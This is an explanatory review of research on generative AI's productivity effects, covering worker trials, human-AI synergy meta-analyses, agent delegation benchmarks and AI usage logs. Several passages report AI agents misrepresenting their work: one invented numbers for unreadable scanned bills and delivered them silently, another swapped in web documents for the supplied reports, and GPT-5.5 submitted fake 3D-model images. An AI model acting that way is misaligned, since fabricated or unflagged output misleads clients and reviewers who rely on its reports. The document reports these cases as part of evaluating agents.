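Researchers can measure how much AI adds to a person's work, and also how much the person adds to the AI's. Most experiments measure only how much the AI adds, because they compare people who have AI with people who don't.

In a randomized trial, researchers choose at random which workers get the AI tool, so the groups with and without it should otherwise be alike. In a staggered rollout, a company gives the tool to some workers earlier than others, and researchers compare those who have it with those still waiting. This comparison works as long as the company didn't start with workers who were about to improve anyway.

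Both designs can show that AI changed how people worked, but they have limits. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) points out that the best-known experiments observe tasks over weeks or months and never follow careers. Experimenters also prefer short tasks that are easy to explain and grade, and AI developers have often replaced the model by the time a journal publishes the results. One worker's gain can also create extra work for a colleague. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* cites data from CircleCI, whose service builds and tests new code automatically. Teams ran 59 percent more of these jobs, but the median team's throughput on its main branch, the shared version of its software, fell by 7 percent. Those data can't show that AI was the cause, but a trial that counted only each programmer's output would have missed the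 decline.

### Writing, consulting and customer support

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 453 college-educated professionals online in early 2023. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email, and earned a bonus for quality. For the second task, a randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. People without access averaged 27 minutes. Access cut this by 11 minutes, or 40 percent, and graders who didn't know who had used ChatGPT rated the work 18 percent higher.

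Weaker writers gained the most from ChatGPT. Those with low grades on the first task improved by one or two points on a seven-point scale and saved about 10 minutes. Strong writers saved about as much time, but their grades stayed the same. The correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it, so first grades predicted second grades less well when people used it.

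Most participants with access to ChatGPT did little of the writing themselves. A third said they submitted its first answer unedited. Those who reported editing were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in its text, and longer editing didn't bring higher grades. Noy and Zhang also had the graders rate raw ChatGPT output, and participants who used ChatGPT scored no higher than that output. Although the experiment was on assistance, many participants in effect delegated the task. The tasks made that easy because they required no knowledge of a particular company and little factual precision. In a follow-up survey, people who didn't find ChatGPT useful at work mostly said it lacked company-specific knowledge.

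*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports a field experiment with management consultants. The "frontier" separates tasks that AI does well from those it does badly, and it is jagged because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides. Consultants with AI did better than those without it on tasks inside the frontier, but they reached the right answer less often on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because it lay outside. The OECD's *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025) likewise concludes from the experimental evidence that the gains depend on how well AI suits the task and whether users can judge its output.

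*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) examined a setting closer to ordinary work. It followed 5,172 customer support agents while their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant for conversations with customers. Agents with access resolved 15 percent more issues per hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The 2023 version of the paper put the gain for novice and low-skilled agents at 34 percent and found suggestive evidence that the assistant passed on the best agents' methods.

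If so, the assistant fits Acemoglu and colleagues' category of expertise-leveling technology, which often harms incumbent workers. None of these studies ran long enough to show how the best agents' pay changes.

AI may not close the gap as completely as the averages suggest. O'Reilly describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 workers who used AI for tasks outside their own field. They brainstormed as well as the experts, but those whose skills were furthest from the field did 13 percent worse at carrying out the work.

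### Coding assistants

Software has attracted the most field experiments. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to build a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, finished 55.8 percent faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, notes that this result became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature, though it came from 95 developers doing one short exercise. Becker, Rush and colleagues, whose own trial had a very different result, add that a server this basic probably resembles much of the code the models were trained on.

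Later studies used more realistic work. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task typical of the company's work. Those with Google's internal AI tools took about 21 percent less time, though the margin of error was large. Engineers who normally spent more hours a day on code were faster with AI.

Cui and colleagues ran field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a large manufacturing company. According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), the 4,867 developers in these experiments completed 26 percent more tasks when they had an AI assistant. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that less experienced developers adopted the assistants more readily and gained more from them.

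*Vibe Coding* describes the 26 percent as roughly half of Peng and colleagues' result, but the 26 percent is an increase in tasks completed, while their 55.8 percent is a reduction in time per task. Someone who needs 55.8 percent less time per task can complete 126 percent more tasks in the same hours, so the gain in the field, measured in tasks, was only about a fifth as large as in the first experiment. The 26 percent also nearly matches the Google result, because 21 percent less time per task means 27 percent more tasks.

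Becker and colleagues point out that counting tasks can also mislead, because a programmer with AI may split the same work into more pieces or write longer code that does nothing extra. Either would raise the count even if the programmer got no more done.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a METR study, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers first listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

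The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. The tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39 percent and machine learning researchers 38 percent.

The developers were good at judging which tasks would take long. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. But they misjudged the effect of the AI, even after many hours of using it. This is a serious problem for the rest of the evidence, because surveys are the most common way of measuring developers' productivity, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026).

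Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and review the results. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Reviewing and cleaning up took 9 percent of their time. AI slowed the developers down most on the tasks they knew best. They also knew a great deal about their projects that nobody had written down, so the AI couldn't use that knowledge.

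The study had only 16 developers, so the true slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may well save time. They also expected more reliable models to speed up even these developers.

### Why the trial became hard to repeat

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers needed 18 percent less time with AI than without it, with a range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4 percent less, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

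METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI wasn't allowed.

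Even a few missing tasks can distort the result. Suppose AI saves 5 percent of the time on eight out of ten equally long tasks and 90 percent on the other two, or 22 percent overall. If the developer keeps those two out of the trial, it measures a saving of only 5 percent. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers and arrived at a speed-up of about 20 percent. Its assumptions were deliberately chosen to favor AI, so the estimate is not a best guess.

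Agents also made it hard to measure how long tasks took, because developers worked on something else while an agent ran. METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials. It is also considering a return to set tasks, which would bring back the artificiality that the first trial avoided. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about how much more value they created with AI. O'Reilly puts their answers at 1.4 to 2 times as much. The first trial gives good reason to doubt such answers, although value can rise more than speed if AI lets people take on more useful work.

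### A person with AI compared with AI alone

To show that a person still contributes when working with AI, an experiment has to test the AI alone as well as the person alone. A large gain over the person working alone could come entirely from the AI.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They call it "human augmentation" when the combination outperforms the person alone, and "synergy" when it outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

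To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary, with a correction for small samples. For human augmentation, g was 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 percent of people without it. For synergy, g was −0.23, so on average the combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

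| Comparison with the better of person and AI | g | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating text, images or other content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The result for creative tasks is based on only 34 measurements and could be zero, but it differs significantly from the result for decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work offers more opportunities to divide the labor, since a person can supply the idea and the AI can fill in the routine details. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer, and the person then chose between them.

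Two tasks from one of these experiments show why it matters whether the person or the AI performs better. Both used the same procedure and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the person's and the AI's mistakes were unrelated, someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right 88 percent of the time on hotel reviews and 95 percent on birds. The people identifying birds came close to 95 percent, but the people judging reviews would have been more accurate if they had accepted every answer from the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are bad at a task are also bad at telling when the AI is wrong.

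Expertise doesn't guarantee good use of AI. When Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions for chest X-rays, the radiologists' diagnoses didn't consistently improve. They gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and didn't account for the overlap between the two.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 30 percent chance of pneumonia, and the AI's reading is independent evidence that should multiply the odds by four. The chance is then 63 percent. If she gives the AI only half the weight it deserves, she multiplies the odds by two and arrives at 46 percent, so she still thinks pneumonia is less likely than not. But if the AI's reading is based on a shadow she has already taken into account, multiplying by four would count the same evidence twice. To weigh the reading correctly, she has to know both how accurate the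 AI is and how much of its evidence is new to her. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these errors, it would usually be better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI than to a radiologist with AI help.

Most of these experiments involved older, specialized AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 measurements from 420 papers. They found human augmentation of 0.53 and synergy of −0.35, much the same pattern as before, though the studies were almost entirely different. People gained more from AI when it was better than they were. Combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better on both measures, but other features of those experiments may explain this.

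Only 171 of the 1,955 measurements, or about 9 percent, come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so there is much less evidence on synergy than on augmentation. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for *AutoAnalysis*. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

The synergy figures also don't account for a person's legal or moral responsibility for a decision, because both analyses measure performance. In the 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues had to leave out tasks that people and AI could do only together, which may be where collaboration is most valuable. Some combinations do perform better than people or AI alone. In one that Kulveit and colleagues cite, people and AI together assessed the quality of medical evidence with 89 to 96 percent accuracy.

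### Whether the gains grow as models improve

The table below converts the results on speed into tasks per hour, assuming that the tasks themselves stay the same.

| Experiment | People | Reported result | Tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 programmers | 55.8% less time | +126% |
| Noy and Zhang | 453 professionals | 40% less time | +67% |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 engineers | 21% less time | +27% |
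| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers | 26% more tasks | +26% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,172 support agents | 15% more issues per hour | +15% |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 developers | 19% more time | −16% |
| METR, returning developers | 10 developers | 18% less time | +22% |
| METR, new developers | 47 developers | 4% less time | +4% |

The largest gains come from short tasks set by experimenters. In the two large studies of ordinary work, people got 15 to 26 percent more done, at the low end of the 10 to 90 percent that Sytsma assumed for researchers with AI tools. These figures apply only to the tasks the researchers counted. If those tasks fill half of someone's working time, 26 percent more output per hour saves about 10 percent of the working week.

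None of this shows directly whether better models help people more. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that the field experiments compare having AI with not having it, so they can't show how the effects of different models compare. Comparing results across experiments is also risky, because they measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of developers' productivity and related outcomes, and a typical study uses five of them.

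METR's returning developers offer the most direct comparison over time. AI had slowed their original group by 19 percent in early 2025, and about a year later METR estimated that it made the returning developers 18 percent faster. AI's effect probably did improve, given how many developers now refuse to work without it, but the estimate comes from only 10 people who were willing to give up AI for half their tasks, so it can't show how large the improvement is. Vaccaro and colleagues' measure of augmentation fell from 0.64 to 0.53, but their two analyses cover different studies, so the drop isn't evidence that augmentation is declining.

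Better models could also increase the gain over working alone while making the person less useful. In the hotel review task, people were 55 percent accurate alone and 69 percent accurate with AI, while the AI alone was 73 percent accurate. People with AI therefore closed 14 of the 18 points between their own accuracy and the AI's. If the AI's accuracy rose to 90 percent and people still closed the same share of the gap, they would be 82 percent accurate with AI. That would be 27 points better than people alone, up from 14, but 8 points worse than the AI alone, up from 4.

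## Tests of handing whole tasks to AI agents

If an AI working alone does better than a person working with it, a firm has a reason to hand over the whole task. Researchers test delegation by giving agents work that professionals have already done, often for a paying client, and asking people to judge whether the agents' version is as good. These tests measure how often agents succeed but not how much time they save. An agent that finishes a seven-hour job in five minutes saves no time if a person has to redo all of it.

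### People and agents on the same 16 tasks

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded how people and AI agents did the same 16 tasks. They hired 48 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork, three for each task, and tested four agents: ChatGPT agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4. The tasks included checking attendance records, modeling stock prices, and designing a logo, and drew on five skills that people use in 287 US occupations involving computer work: data analysis, engineering, computation, writing, and design.

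On tasks that both the agents and the freelancers completed successfully, the agents took 88.3 percent less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the OpenHands agent cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude. But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower.

Some of the failures were also hard to notice. One agent couldn't read the amounts on scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered a spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. A reviewer who looked only at the spreadsheet would have had no reason to doubt it. To catch the invented numbers, she would have had to check them against the bills, which is a large part of the original job. Another agent had trouble with the company reports it had received and searched the web for replacements.

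The freelancers could use any software, so Wang and colleagues could also compare ways of using AI. Freelancers who used it for augmentation, giving it a particular step such as finding design ideas, worked 24.3 percent faster than those who used no AI. Freelancers who used it for automation, letting it do the entire task and then reviewing and debugging the result, were 17.7 percent slower.

This comparison can't show whether assistance is better than delegation. Only 24.5 percent of the freelancers' recorded workflows involved AI, or about 12 out of 48, and three-quarters of those were augmentation, so the slowdown was measured in about three people. The freelancers also chose how to use AI, and Wang and colleagues suggest that those with less expertise were more likely to hand over the whole task.

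A difference in skill alone could reverse the result. Suppose an expert needs 60 minutes for a task without AI and a novice needs 90. If the novice delegates the task and finishes in 71 minutes, she saves 21 percent of her time but still takes 18 percent longer than the expert. A randomized trial could separate the effect of delegation from the effect of skill, but it would need newer agents, since all four in this study date from 2025 or earlier.

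### GDPval and the cost of a failed attempt

OpenAI's test of professional work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), has far more tasks and also estimates how much delegation saves. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts from the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's. These experts weren't told which was which but could sometimes guess, for instance because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

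The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6 percent of comparisons. Two experts who judged the same comparison agreed only 71 percent of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues then estimated how much time an expert would save by trying a model first. The expert runs the model, reviews the result and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task by hand. If the model takes M minutes, the review R minutes and the task H minutes by hand, and the model succeeds with probability w, the expected time is:

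M + R + (1 − w) × H

On the 220 tasks, experts averaged 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review the model's output. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per task and succeeded 39 percent of the time, leaving the expert to do the other 61 percent. The expected time per task is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. This makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as working without the model, although GPT-5 itself is 90 times as fast as the expert. The cost per task falls from $361 to about $307.

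| Model | Success rate | Speed, ignoring failures | Speed with review and redoing | Savings factor on cost with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.90x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.13x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.18x |

The time saved, as a percentage of the time the task takes by hand, is the model's success rate minus the percentage spent running the model and reviewing its output. For GPT-5, that is 39 − 28, or 11 percent. The expert would have finished sooner without GPT-4o, which succeeded in one task out of eight.

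Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that the work would go 1.39 times as fast if the expert instead kept running GPT-5 until the result was good enough. This assumes that every attempt has the same 39 percent chance of success. If the model succeeded 78 percent of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half, its average would still be 39 percent, but the expert would keep trying forever on the tasks it can't do. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out that an expert who explains what went wrong should improve the model's chances on the next attempt.

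The estimate for a single attempt is probably too low in one respect, because it treats every losing result as useless. Other experts who examined GPT-5's losing results most often called them acceptable but worse than the professional's version. They rated about 29 percent of these, or roughly 18 percent of all results, as bad or catastrophic. An expert who redid only the bad or catastrophic ones would work about 2.2 times as fast as by hand.

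The estimate also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every bad result. About 3 percent of the failures were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. If the reviewer missed one in five of these, and each miss cost the firm $15,000, the losses would cancel the saving of $54 per task.

GDPval's instructions are more complete than those most workers get. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. GDPval also excludes work that depends on talking to other people, using a company's own software or knowing things that nobody has written down. Models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours.

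All these scores are for models from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the company's 2026 flagship model as state of the art on professional work, but that compares it with other models, not with professionals. If a newer model succeeded on 80 percent of the tasks and reviews took as long as before, an expert would save 52 percent of the time and work about twice as fast. Even a model that never failed would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast, because each review takes almost two hours.

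### The Remote Labor Index

Agents did far worse when researchers gave them entire freelance projects. For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, most of them past jobs they bought from freelancers on Upwork. Each includes the client's instructions, the files needed for the work and the finished product. The projects range from architecture and animation to audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages were higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

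Three people judge each agent's work as a reasonable client would. A project counts as automated if the majority would accept the work and consider it at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index came out in October 2025, Manus had the highest automation rate, 2.5 percent. The projects it automated were worth $1,720, or 1.2 percent of the $143,991 total. GPT-5 automated 1.7 percent of the projects.

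Evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36 percent and corrupted files in 18 percent. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one picture to the next. But agents matched professionals on some jobs, such as separating vocals from music, making logos, writing reports and programming interactive charts.

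The scores have since risen quickly. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported on an update in July 2026 that added three newer models. The rates below are from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| Agent or model | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | Before July 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
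| Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, a slightly higher rate of 16.1 percent, an initial result based on 218 of the 240 projects. The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026) reports in *AI打工大排行* that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation, and that the rate would have been 14.6 percent if Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects.

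Better models explain only part of the increase. In the July tests, a second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files, comparing them with the instructions and sending the work back for corrections. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. The average project price was $633, so a client who let Fable 5 try every project and got usable work 15.8 percent of the time would avoid paying freelancers about $100 per project on average. If the agent spent the full $150 each time, the client would lose money even before counting the cost of checking the results.

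AI was also a poor judge of the finished work. According to Xinzhiyuan, automated judges calibrated on older models overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which an evaluator could detect only by opening the model itself. This somewhat supports Catalini and colleagues' concern that an AI checker may share the weaknesses of the AI it checks. An AI critic can still improve a draft, but its approval is weak evidence that a client would accept the work.

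Xinzhiyuan also notes that on the Remote Labor Index, unlike in programming, projects that take people longer are not consistently harder for AI. A firm therefore can't assume that shorter jobs are safer to delegate.

Newer models do better on tasks whose results are easier to verify. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 long professional tasks with verifiable outcomes. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest pass rate at 45.9 percent, and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6 percent, so even the best agent fails more than half the tasks. These tasks differ from the freelance projects, so the gap between 46 percent here and 16 percent on those projects doesn't measure recent progress.

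### What expert feedback can rescue

A failed attempt can still be useful, because a person can tell the agent what to fix. In *UpBench*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 322 real jobs from Upwork, their employer. They chose simple, fixed-price jobs with clear instructions. For each one, an experienced freelancer wrote 5 to 20 criteria, such as a word count or the columns a spreadsheet should have. An agent's work passed only if it met every criterion marked critical or important. If it failed, a freelancer explained which criteria it had missed and the agent tried again.

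| Model | Completed alone | Completed after one round of feedback | Share of retried jobs rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

After one round of feedback, agents completed about a fifth of the jobs they had failed, but Yi and colleagues didn't test whether the agents would have completed some of these on a second try without help. GPT-5 completed about 20 percent of all jobs on its first try and, with feedback, 19 percent of the failed ones on its second. The failed jobs were presumably harder than average, so feedback probably helped, but the experiment can't show how much.

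Yi and colleagues also worked out which approach is best for jobs of different value. If a successful job is worth V and an approach succeeds with probability s at a cost of c, the approach's expected net value is s × V − c. AI alone is best for low-value jobs because it costs little. AI with feedback is best for medium-value jobs, where the higher success rate justifies paying for the feedback. People alone are best for the most valuable jobs, where a failure loses more than their work costs. Yi and colleagues treat the boundaries between these groups as approximate because the quality of the model, the kind of task and the price of labor all shift them.

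Made-up costs show how such boundaries arise. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4 costs $1 per job alone and $10 with feedback, and a freelancer costs $100 and succeeds 95 percent of the time. The best choice would be AI alone for jobs worth less than about $79, AI with feedback for jobs worth $79 to $205, and a freelancer for jobs worth more. If AI with feedback cost more than about $21, it would never be the best choice.

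This comparison leaves out the approach that Patwardhan and colleagues studied, in which a person redoes only the jobs the AI fails. Suppose the buyer pays $1 for the AI's attempt and $9 for a check that catches every failure, then hires the freelancer for the 60 percent of jobs that fail. The average cost is about $70 per job, and 97 percent of jobs succeed. That is cheaper and more reliable than hiring the freelancer for every job, however valuable the job is. Using only people makes sense only if checking is expensive or unreliable, which isn't necessarily true of high-priced jobs.

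### A software port and two research projects

Two cases from 2026 show how much the results of handing whole tasks to AI agents depend on how the work is checked. Jarred Sumner used AI agents to port Bun, the program he created to run JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The port took 11 days and came to 535,496 lines, with one engineer supervising. To read all of it in that time, the engineer would have had to read about 100 lines a minute for eight hours a day without a break.

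When an AI agent ports a program, developers can check whether the new version works without reading every line, because the original shows what it should do. They can run the same tests on both versions and investigate any differences. Agents can also run the tests and correct their own mistakes before a person gets involved. Tests can't find errors in situations they don't cover, and they are a weak guide to whether people will be able to maintain the new code. But they let one person supervise far more work than anyone could review by hand.

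*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Agents running on Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol led to a similar outcome.

Open-ended research has no earlier version to compare the results with. A test can show that the code runs, but not that the agents chose an informative experiment or drew the right conclusion from it. Judging that required people who had already worked on the same question, and most firms that delegate research won't have them. The original authors may also have preferred their own approach, and two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate. Still, the agents did the engineering but failed at the part that was hardest to check.

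### Where delegation beats assistance

None of these studies randomly assigned people to delegate a task or to do it with AI assistance, but their figures give a rough idea of how good an agent has to be for delegation to save more time than assistance. In the two large field studies of assistance, Brynjolfsson and colleagues and Cui and colleagues found that people got 15 to 26 percent more done, which saves 13 to 21 percent of their time per task. On GDPval's tasks, running the model and reviewing its output takes 28 percent as long as doing the task by hand. The agent therefore has to succeed on more than about 41 to 49 percent of tasks. In 2025, GPT-5 fell just short of that range, while Claude Opus 4.1 was within it at 47.6 percent, counting ties.

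Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge a project that had taken a freelancer 28.9 hours. At that speed, an agent would have to complete only about 14 to 21 percent of projects to save more time than assistance would, assuming the projects it completes are of average length. Manus was far below that range in October 2025, and Fable 5 was within it by July 2026. But the evaluators were quick partly because they could compare the agent's work with a finished professional version, which a client doesn't have. If a review took a tenth as long as the project, the agent would have to complete 23 to 31 percent, and Fable 5 would fall short.

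The range also changes if assistance improves, and time isn't the only resource that matters, as Fable 5's budget shows. Delegation has the clearest advantage where a machine can test the result, as with the software port, or where a person can judge it at a glance or by ear, as with a logo or a separated vocal track. Assistance is still better for open-ended research, for work that depends on unwritten knowledge, and for tasks like the scanned bills, where finding an error takes nearly as long as doing the work.

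Firms can also choose which jobs to delegate. An agent that completes 16 percent of all projects is poor value for a client who tries it on everything, but it could be good value for a studio that uses it only to separate vocals. The average success rate therefore understates what delegation is already worth to buyers who know which jobs an agent does well. It is also a poor guide to how many such jobs exist in the wider economy, because the Remote Labor Index leaves out work that requires a team or conversations with the client.

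## Usage records of how people and firms deploy AI

AI companies' logs record some of the jobs that buyers already choose to give to AI. The most detailed public record is the Anthropic Economic Index, which covers only Claude, Anthropic's family of models. For each edition, Anthropic samples conversations, has a Claude model label them, and publishes totals that don't reveal what any one user wrote.

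### Five patterns of use

The labels sort conversations into five patterns, which Anthropic groups as automation or augmentation.

| Pattern | What the user does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task and gets the result with little back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and sends Claude corrections as needed | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works through a task together with Claude | Augmentation |
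| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on her own work | Augmentation |

A claims handler who tells Claude to translate a customer's letter is automating. If she writes the reply herself and asks Claude whether it is clear, she is augmenting. Automation here means only that a person delegated a task. We can't tell from the label whether her employer then needed fewer handlers, or whether anyone would have translated the letter otherwise.

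In August 2025, the split between automation and augmentation depended heavily on how people reached the model. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found automation in 77 percent of business use through the programming interface, which lets companies connect Claude to their own software, and in about 50 percent of use in the chat product, Claude.ai. Much of the gap comes from the interface. A program that sends thousands of invoices to a model overnight has no one present to discuss them, even if the same company's employees use the chat product all day.

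The chat figures, which Anthropic (2026) published in its January edition, have moved back and forth since January 2025. The feedback-loop column below is the automation total minus the directive share. A few conversations fit neither automation nor augmentation.

| Month | Directive | Feedback loop | All automation | All augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 14% | 41% | 56% |
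| August 2025 | 39% | 10% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 13% | 45% | 52% |

In August 2025, automation exceeded augmentation for the first time, but it had fallen behind again three months later. Anthropic still sees a slow trend toward automation, which the August figure exaggerated. The company suggests that new features such as file creation and persistent memory led people to return to working step by step with Claude. The trade publication PPC Land reported that augmentation had reached 53 percent by February 2026.

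Business use moved the same way in February, but more abruptly. The March edition of the Index (Anthropic, 2026) reported a sharp drop in automation through the programming interface. PPC Land attributes the drop to how the Index classifies work done by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had come to account for a large share of that traffic. Claude Code splits a job into many small requests, and the Index labels each as a separate task. If a programmer gave one instruction and left for an hour, the Index might record dozens of fragments, none of which looks like a person handing over a project. The drop therefore probably doesn't mean that companies went back to doing the work themselves.

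The June 2026 edition gives no overall split in its main text, but it compares the same kinds of work across products. Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, from scripts to blog posts, the rating was higher in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork, an agent product for office work. About two-thirds of the average 0.37-point gap arose because people delegated more of the same task in Claude Code. The median session that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. The rating gap shrank but didn't disappear when Anthropic compared sessions on the same model.

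Automation can therefore rise rapidly overall even if chat use stays about evenly split between automation and augmentation. Suppose automation makes up 45 percent of chat use and 77 percent of use elsewhere. If chat's share of all use falls from 80 to 50 percent, automation rises from 51 to 61 percent of the total, even if nobody changes how they use either product.

### What the labels miss

Changing the model that labels conversations can change the measured share of automation even when people's behavior stays the same. Appel and colleagues used a newer Claude model to label the August 2025 conversations than they had used for the previous edition. When they relabeled the August sample with the older model, the automation share was 45 percent instead of 49. That difference is as large as the decline in automation between August and November. Directive use still rose significantly with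 the older labels, so the increase up to August was probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The result also depends on which patterns count as automation. In one of Anthropic's examples of a feedback loop, a user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Most people would call this assistance, because the user reads each draft and steers the next. Only the directive pattern is strictly delegation. If feedback loops are counted as collaboration, people collaborated with Claude in roughly 70, 57 and 65 percent of conversations in the three months above, and automation was a minority in each.

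Transcripts also don't show whether the user later rewrote a draft, checked it against source documents, or sent it unread. Many chats aren't for work, either. In February 2026, 42 percent of Claude.ai conversations were personal and 12 percent were for coursework, so the split between augmentation and automation can shift because more people ask about recipes or fewer students write essays.

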